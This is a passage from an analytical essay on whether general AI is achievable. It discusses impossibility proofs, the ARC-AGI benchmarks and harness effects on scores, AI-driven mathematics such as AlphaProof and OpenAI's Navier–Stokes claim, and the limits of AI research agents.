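In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the claim is about examples of human behavior, while the proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn from every such source. For example, if a source paired each situation with a reply scrambled by a secret code, no learner could work out the pattern in a reasonable time. But human behavior has a great deal of structure, and a learning method needs to suit only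 that structure.

Protein folding offers a comparison. Finding the best fold is NP-hard even in some highly simplified models, if the method has to work for every possible chain. AlphaFold 2 still predicts structures well because it only has to handle proteins that evolution produced, and those have regularities a network can learn.

To repair the proof, one would have to define human-like behavior precisely and show that this behavior in particular is hard to learn. One would also have to account for the biases built into the learning method, which can make some patterns easy to learn and others nearly impossible. Guerzhoy thinks these barriers are fundamental. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

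Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that the burden of proof is now on the optimists. A summary of their theorem by Neerlandistiek (2024) includes the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and nobody has written down the assumptions that would make human behavior learnable. But engineers rarely wait for such assumptions to be written down, and nobody had done so for proteins either.

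Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning to behave like a person from examples of what people do. Under most definitions of AGI, a system has to be able to do the tasks that people can, but it can do them by any method. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without seeing any human games, and reasoning models learn partly from automatic checks on their own attempts, which the imagined engineer doesn't have.

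## ARC-AGI: a test meant to resist practice and search

In 2019, François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, a test made of small puzzles that each follow a new rule. The Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, keeps the same rules as it grows. Chollet designed the test to measure intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test and pays prizes for progress on it.

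### A small invented task

Each task shows usually about three pairs of colored grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver must apply the same rule to a new grid and get every cell correct in at most two attempts. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colors.

Suppose the first pair starts with a blue block of five cells on the left and a red block of two on the right, and only the blue block remains afterward. The rule might be to keep the blue block, the one on the left, or the largest. In the second pair, a red block of six cells on the left stays and a blue block of three on the right is removed, which rules out keeping the blue block. In the third, a yellow block of four on the right stays and a green block of two on the left is removed, which rules out keeping the one on the left.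 The rule must be to keep the largest block. If the new grid has a gray block of three cells and an orange block of seven, the answer is the same grid with only the orange block.

Chollet wanted a test on which developers couldn't raise a system's score just by giving it more training data. Each task has its own rule, so memorized answers to earlier tasks don't help, and three examples are too few for ordinary training. The tasks require only what children know by about the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count a few of them, so training on the whole web should give a system no advantage. The official scores come from tasks that ARC Prize keeps private.

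ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of its tasks. For the later versions, this means that at least two of the people who tried each task solved it. The average person scores about 76% on the first version and 60% on the second, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the test.

### How systems climbed the first two versions

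Search worked better than Chollet had hoped. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through short programs. Such a search starts with a library of simple operations, such as rotating the grid or keeping the largest block. It combines them in every order and keeps any program that reproduces all the examples. With 20 operations there are 400 two-step programs, 8,000 three-step programs and 160,000 four-step programs, so the number grows exponentially, as it did in the maze. The people who wrote the library supplied much of the insight, as Deep Blue's engineers had done for chess.

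In 2024 a team called the ARChitects scored 53.5% with test-time training. For each task, their system rotated, reflected and recolored the examples, then briefly trained its network on these variants before answering. Three examples in eight orientations give 24 variants, and swapping colors gives thousands more. The network's weights therefore changed for every task, unlike those of an ordinary language model.

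The result that made ARC famous came that December, from a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. With six attempts per task it scored 75.7% at a cost of $26 a task, and with 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5% at about $4,500. The last 12 points came from more search, at over 170 times the price. Reasoning training probably explains most of the rest, since language models without it still did poorly on these tasks in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training text. (OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public tasks, so practice may have helped.)

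A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, about 390 times cheaper than the expensive o3 run. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of this saving to fewer attempts per task, which does explain the fall from $4,500 for the expensive o3 run to $26 for the six-attempt run. But GPT-5.2 Pro beat the six-attempt run by 15 points at less than half its cost, so the model itself must have become better at these tasks.

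ARC Prize had meanwhile released ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the format but combined more steps in each rule, and tasks that had taken people about 30 seconds now took about five minutes. The ARChitects' 2024 system managed only about 2.5%. Scores then rose much faster than they had on the first version:

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | When | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
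| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, got there largely by practice. It invented 266,000 similar puzzles to train a small model, and added test-time training. (Contest entries had strict limits on computing and faced a separate set of private tasks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others.)

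The startup Poetiq left Google's Gemini model unchanged and built a harness around it, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The harness had Gemini repeatedly propose a solution, check it against the examples and revise it. This raised the score by 23 points at 38 times the cost, so the gain came mostly from search.

It is less clear what produced the highest score. Google's Deep Think mode had scored 45.1% at $77 a task a few months earlier, so it improved greatly while becoming cheaper. More search alone wouldn't achieve that. Google may have built a model that reasons better, or the model may have been trained on many similar puzzles.

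Deep Think seems to have had practice with ARC. ARC's files store colors as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colors, yet the model's written reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data must be well represented in what the model learned, though they can't say how much this raised its score or whether Google intended it. A developer could go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private tasks would be truly new to the model, which would resemble Chollet's lookup table but store ways of reasoning instead of answers.

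Chollet's later view of reasoning models follows from this. He and his colleagues accept that the models have some real ability to handle new problems, but think it is reliable only in fields that the training data cover well and where a verifier can check the answers. They say human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way. The contrast seems exaggerated. In a well-known experiment, most people fail a logic puzzle about letters and numbers but solve one with the same structure when it concerns who is old enough to drink beer.

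### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colors and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried hard to make practice useless. They treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They also made the private games harder than the 25 public ones, with mostly different mechanics.

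The score depends on how few actions a system needs on its first try. If a fairly good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a system that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

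The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It had done well on ARC-AGI-2 a month earlier, but here it apparently couldn't finish even most of the easy opening levels. In a 2025 preview contest, a much simpler program scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by informed trial and error. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. The final test used different games, so the two scores aren't comparable. The survey's claim that AI scores 13% on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the preview contest.

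### What the harness lets a model remember

Part of the low score came from how ARC Prize ran the test. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that could win at *Pokémon*, scored so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. This was like learning a card game with a record of past moves and some brief notes, but no memory of the thinking behind them.

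When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games, so "humans score 100%" overstates the average human's performance here as well.

GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, and ARC Prize tested it in two ways. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, so the hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next and the software condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs on the semi-private games:

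| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%, since both scores came from the standard harness. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with an adapter. The fair comparison still shows a large improvement, and it came from the model. The adapter added the remaining 37 points and made the runs cheaper. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off than it did at full reasoning in the standard harness. This effect is not limited to OpenAI's models, since a harness that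 Nvidia built took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game, but the score stayed at zero on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such tools reflect their builders' cleverness and don't carry over to new games.

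This objection is much weaker against the adapter. According to TNW, the adapter consists of documented features that any developer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary scaffolding that rivals can't use. The adapter contains no advice about games. Most people would think it odd to measure how well someone learns while making her forget, after every move, any reasoning she hadn't written down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score does measure how well a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down.

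Astra did well at this, and its notes offer a clue to what improved. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, what it carries and which way it faces. The screen has 4,096 cells, but this line holds much of what the next move depends on. Like the underground diagram, it is a better representation, but Astra made this one during play. In a separate trial, where it could write and run code, Astra also used search, building a maze solver and later a program to predict the movements of patrols. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also trained it on similar games.

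### "More with more"

Vahdati and colleagues finished their survey before any of this. Using a distinction from Krakauer and Mitchell, they argue that AI systems do "more with more", adding data and computation to solve more tasks, whereas intelligence means doing more with less. Their example of doing more with less is the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without tracking individual molecules. They base their criticism of AI on the steep drop in scores from each version of ARC to the next and the high cost of AI compared with people.

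The drop in scores between the first two versions was shrinking even in the survey's own figures. Most systems lost more than half their score, but Gemini 3 Deep Think went only from 96% to 84.6%. The survey's figures are also hard to reconcile with its cost argument. It puts a person's work on an ARC-AGI-1 task at 30 to 60 cents and says that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much. But it also lists Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% for 17 cents a task, which is both cheaper and better than the average person.

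The survey's energy comparison is worse. It assumes a person uses 2,400 joules and claims that AI uses one million to ten million times as much. A million times 2,400 joules is 667 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $133 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If 17 cents covers Gemini 3 Flash's electricity, the model can use at most about 1,300 times as much energy as a person. That is still a large gap, but roughly a thousand times smaller than the survey's lower figure.

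ARC-AGI-3 introduces a new measure of efficiency, the number of actions taken. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to stay ahead of machines on this measure.

Astra still cost more than people did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra's cost per game was therefore roughly 27 times the fee for a human attempt. But people failed many of their attempts. If they solved half, each solved game cost about $31, and the ratio falls to 11. AI prices have been dropping quickly, so I would not base a theory of intelligence on that ratio.

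Efficient learning doesn't guarantee generality any more than skill does. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and gets no training before it sees a task. It learns each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples, in about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. By Chollet's standard this is very efficient learning, though its designers built in some knowledge of grids and symmetry. But it can only do ARC puzzles, which makes it one of the narrowest systems in the survey.

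### What a fixed test can show

OpenAI claims that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this model. ARC Prize agrees about the score but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had also said before launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

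Chollet had already described this procedure in December 2024, though it can look like moving the goalposts. He said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that criterion, replacing the test is part of the measurement, and how long each version lasts is the figure to watch. Systems took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and eleven months to reach about the same level on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months, if one counts the adapter.

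The shrinking intervals fit the continuum view, in which the gap closes as abilities accumulate. They may also reflect the test's fame, since four leading laboratories reported ARC scores in 2025, and a company that publishes its score has a reason to try to raise it.

Whether a game is new to a player depends on what the player has played before. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game, but it can't measure how much the system practiced beforehand, and Chollet's definition requires both measurements. A model trained on ten million similar games could get the same score as a model that is good at learning new ones. Telling them apart would require the training records, which the companies keep private. No fixed test can solve this problem on its own, however carefully its designers choose the tasks.

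The first scores on each new version are more informative, because developers have had no chance to prepare. ARC-AGI-2 started at about 3% and ARC-AGI-3 at 0.5%, whereas first scores should rise with each version if models are becoming more general. This favors the threshold view's claim that skill on one test doesn't carry over to the next. But ARC Prize designs its tests to be hard for current AI, which partly explains the low first scores, and the harness's limited memory lowered the ARC-AGI-3 score further.

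A fairer trial would use new games that designers chose without checking how AI does on them, and would test models that finished training before the games were made and can keep their memory. It could also retest the models on the same games a month later, since ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model retains what it learned. A person who had mastered a game would probably still remember how to play it after a month.

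## Mathematics: search with proofs that can be checked

A model can't have memorized the answer to an unsolved mathematics problem, so solving one avoids some of the doubt about ARC scores, which may reflect practice on similar puzzles. Mathematics also has an advantage over most other research, because a computer can check a proposed proof even if nobody knew beforehand what it would look like. A company with a promising new drug, by contrast, has to wait years for trial results.

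### What a proof assistant checks

Most systems in this field use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Whoever writes the proof enters a formal statement and then a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean shows what is left to prove.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers *n* and *m* is even. The first tactic unpacks the word "even", so that *n* = *a* + *a* and *m* = *b* + *b*. The second proposes *a* + *b* as half of the sum. That leaves

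$$(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b)$$

and a tactic that rearranges sums finishes the proof. If the writer had proposed *a* + *a* as half of the sum, the last tactic would have failed.

Finding the right tactics is the hard part. If 50 tactics look plausible at each point and a proof needs 20 of them, the search space contains

$$50^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{33}$$

sequences, while checking one finished sequence often takes only seconds. Such cheap checking lets a program make its own training data, as AlphaGo Zero did.

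Lean only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended claim, and this is easy to get wrong. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless statement that involves subtraction may be much easier to prove than the one its author had in mind.

### AlphaProof: tactics as moves

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, with tactics in place of moves. Its tree search differs from the one for Go mainly because a tactic can split a goal into several parts that each need a proof, such as separate cases for even and odd numbers. The search therefore scores a split by its hardest part, much as a chess program scores a move by the opponent's best reply.

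The system works as follows, with the figures from *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026):

1. A version of Gemini translates about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. Because it translates many of them in several ways, this produces some 80 million formal statements.
2. A network learns from proofs that people wrote in Lean. It can then suggest tactics for a given goal and estimate how many more steps the proof will take.
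3. A tree search uses these suggestions to look for a proof or a disproof of each statement, while Lean rejects any tactic that fails.
4. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the tactics in it more likely. The improved network goes back to step 3, where it can now solve harder statements.
5. If a problem still resists, the system generates many variants of it, such as special cases, and trains on those before trying the original again.

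Translation mistakes in the first step do little harm. If the translator turns "at most" into "at least", the result is a different problem, but AlphaProof can still practice on it. The last step resembles the test-time training that worked well on ARC puzzles.

In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. One was the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A companion program solved the geometry problem, and together the two scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in all.

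### AlphaEvolve: changing programs and keeping the best

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for programs rather than proofs:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. The system chooses some of the best programs so far and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for a Gemini language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
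4. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
5. The system keeps the high scorers, along with some that are merely different, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. It then returns to step 2.

Its best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. A shortcut that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. (An older method needs even fewer, but it fails when the entries are themselves matrices.)

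Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices. A program can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, use the shortcut on the blocks, and then use it again inside each block. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns allows six levels of this, so the number of multiplications falls to

$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^6 \approx 0.88$$

of what Strassen's method needs, a saving of 12%. Genewein and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with improvements to production chip circuits.

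An evaluator can give partial credit, unlike Lean, which rejects a proof with even one missing step. If the task is to pack circles into a square, a slightly denser packing gets a slightly higher score, so the search can improve the packing little by little. But AlphaEvolve's score can't show that nothing better exists, and someone has to be able to write the evaluator.

### General models, from school sums to open problems

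General-purpose language models started out much weaker at mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a 2021 test of simple word problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and OpenAI's model scored 55%. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI reasoning model each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof, they read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contest's time limit.

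FrontierMath Tier 4 is a harder test, made up of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned and whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But if Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, they would account for less than half of the rise, even if every one had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. The scores also call for caution because OpenAI paid for much of the test and has had access to many of its problems.

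Epoch also assembled 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget for each, Astra solved two, or 3%. Somebody had already solved every FrontierMath problem, so some combination of known techniques was sure to work. Known techniques may not be enough for an open Erdős problem, even with a larger budget.

OpenAI's own 2026 announcements look much more impressive, partly because they list successes. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, each with a proof in Lean. It put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per result. He noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

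### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density that nobody can compress, the main one is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \nabla^2 u - \nabla p + f$$

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity and *f* is any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, or show that they can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a breakdown. A fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, reaches unlimited speed in a finite time.

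For almost any flow, one can rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it, so a breakdown is easy to construct if the force can also become infinite. It is harder to find a flow that makes the equation's terms grow without limit but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up. It meets the official conditions for a disproof, which allow an outside force, but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one.

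According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working in parallel and exchanging messages, found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had produced around 130 billion tokens, roughly a million novels' worth of text. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

People made several important choices during the search. They started it after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, they moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used software to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. But nobody gave the agents a strategy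 for the proof itself, whereas Meyerson and colleagues had supplied one for the Tower of Hanoi. Supporters of the threshold view who say that search can execute a strategy but can't find one have to explain this result.

The rumor concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved the related problem with an outside force. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from that week, notes that they built on a program two other mathematicians had begun and that they relied on Lean too. They accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denied this but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

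### A correct theorem with a different proof

Lean's approval gave mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to trust the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain the gap with a small example. Someone claims that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and argues that it equals

$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

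The claim is true but the argument is wrong. At *x* = 0, the original expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, but this doesn't support the argument they started with.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest version in Lean needs five and uses a different sum. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

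The same researchers argue that no computation can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose in general, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Like van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning, this claim covers every possible case, so a particular paper may be much easier to translate. As a modest remedy, *Unit* (2026), which presents another proof checker, suggests giving each lemma and definition in the formal proof a named counterpart in the written one, so that readers can compare them.

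### What others have checked since October

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, it succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company told Dent (2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*) that most results came from one prompt to a single agent, but outsiders can't test this claim until OpenAI releases the model.

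Three more results followed on October 26. One proves the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around, for any number of dimensions. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI's warning that practical methods will need much more research, so the combinatorial explosion is still a practical problem. The third proves that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object.

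By late November 2026 these claims had received very different amounts of checking:

| Result | Checked in Lean | Checked by people outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | Yes, though the written proof differs | Still in progress |
| 722 manuscripts | About 42% of the main results | Only in part; OpenAI has withdrawn 3 and revised 14 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes | In progress, by a group of experts |
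| Yang–Mills existence | Yes, in about a million lines | Five physicists accepted it on November 10 |

Even an accepted solution to Navier–Stokes must be published and scrutinized for at least two years before the Clay Institute considers a prize, TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains. OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

The withdrawn manuscripts all depended on one argument with a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A complete Lean check of that argument would have exposed the error. The 42% figure comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT. He expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.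 If one in twenty of the more than 200 unchecked results were wrong, readers would have no easy way to identify the ten or so bad ones. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the experts include the people who proposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. OpenAI convened a committee of physicists, who accepted the Yang–Mills result after checking that the formal statement matched the problem. They relied on Lean for the rest, a shortcut that only a proof assistant makes possible. They say they do not fully understand the unpublished 1,147-page written proof.

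Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof extends work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says that Balaban's program had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. So this result may owe more to patient work than to new insight. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such program to extend, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

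### Have general models overtaken the specialists?

AlphaProof lost its lead at the Olympiad within a year to models that can also draft letters and write software. That is what Sutton's bitter lesson would predict, and it supports the continuum view. It is also a reason to doubt that narrow gains will last, since a company that had spent years on a specialized theorem prover would have lost its advantage by the next summer.

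The specialized systems kept up for a while. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system that searches for proofs in Lean, also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems on that year's Putnam, a famously hard competition for American and Canadian university students. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also written Lean versions of solutions to open Erdős problems. But since September 2026, the most striking results have come from OpenAI's internal model.

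It is hard to say how general that model's success is, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its training was mathematics, and a broad model can still have been trained far more on one subject than on others. The two approaches have also drawn on each other. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve both used Gemini, and general models were trained to reason using automatic checks on their own attempts, much as AlphaProof was. The general systems that overtook the specialized ones therefore still use some of their methods.

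Specialized systems seem most likely to lose their lead where general models can practice against the same verifier. Lean, for example, is free, and anyone can generate more problems for it. AlphaFold 2's advantage depended on protein structures, and a general model can't get more of those by reasoning longer. A specialized system's discoveries remain useful even after people stop using the system, so the method with 48 multiplications will still work when nobody uses AlphaEvolve.

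### Research that no program can check

A skeptic could accept every one of these results and still say that they depend on the verifier. Suppose a system solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts, and its developers run 300 attempts. If they can check each attempt in Lean, the chance that they end up with a proof they can trust is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If a reviewer who accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones replaced Lean, the reviewer would accept, on average, three right answers and about 15 wrong ones, so five out of six accepted answers would be wrong. More search wouldn't lower that share, because it would produce more right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

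In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on work of this second sort. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers. The questions were how far developers can control a language model's personality traits, and how to detect that new data differ from the data used to build a model. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own use and extra money for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the original authors graded the results.

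The agents did all the engineering, including repairs to crashing machines and hundreds of experiments. But the researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents used less than half of their money, and when AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

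The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. However, a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, so newer agents may do better.

Mathematical problems also come with a fixed question, whereas these agents had to decide what evidence would answer theirs. A verifier is not enough by itself, since OpenAI's model failed on most of the 4,000 problems it tried. But a system doesn't always need one while it works. The models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote in prose, and OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes argument before Astra put it into Lean. Practice on checkable problems apparently taught these systems to judge arguments that no program was checking, at least within mathematics.

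Extending that judgement to research with no clear right answer may depend on AI reviewers becoming good enough to train against. The reviewers in this experiment raised many of the same objections as the human experts and almost never recommended acceptance. But both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognized bad research or would have rejected anything. A trial that included some good papers would help distinguish the two.

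## What advances short of general intelligence are worth, and what they predict

The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research papers and then drew poor conclusions from the results. A researcher with such an agent would save the engineering time but would still have to do the thinking. That could make her slightly more productive or several times more, depending on how much of her time had gone to engineering.

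### The part that stays slow

Suppose AI makes 70% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. Work that took 100 hours now takes 30 + 7 = 37, so output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.3 + 0.7/10} = \frac{1}{0.37} \approx 2.7$$

If the 70% took no time at all, the factor would still be only 1/0.3, or 3.3.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Output if that share goes ten times faster | Output if that share takes no time |
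|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

In the 70% case, the work that AI doesn't speed up now takes 81% of the working day. Making the work it does speed up ten times faster again would add only 21% to output, while making half of the remaining work ten times faster would add 57%. So as AI improves, it becomes less valuable to make it better at tasks it already does and more valuable to make it more general.

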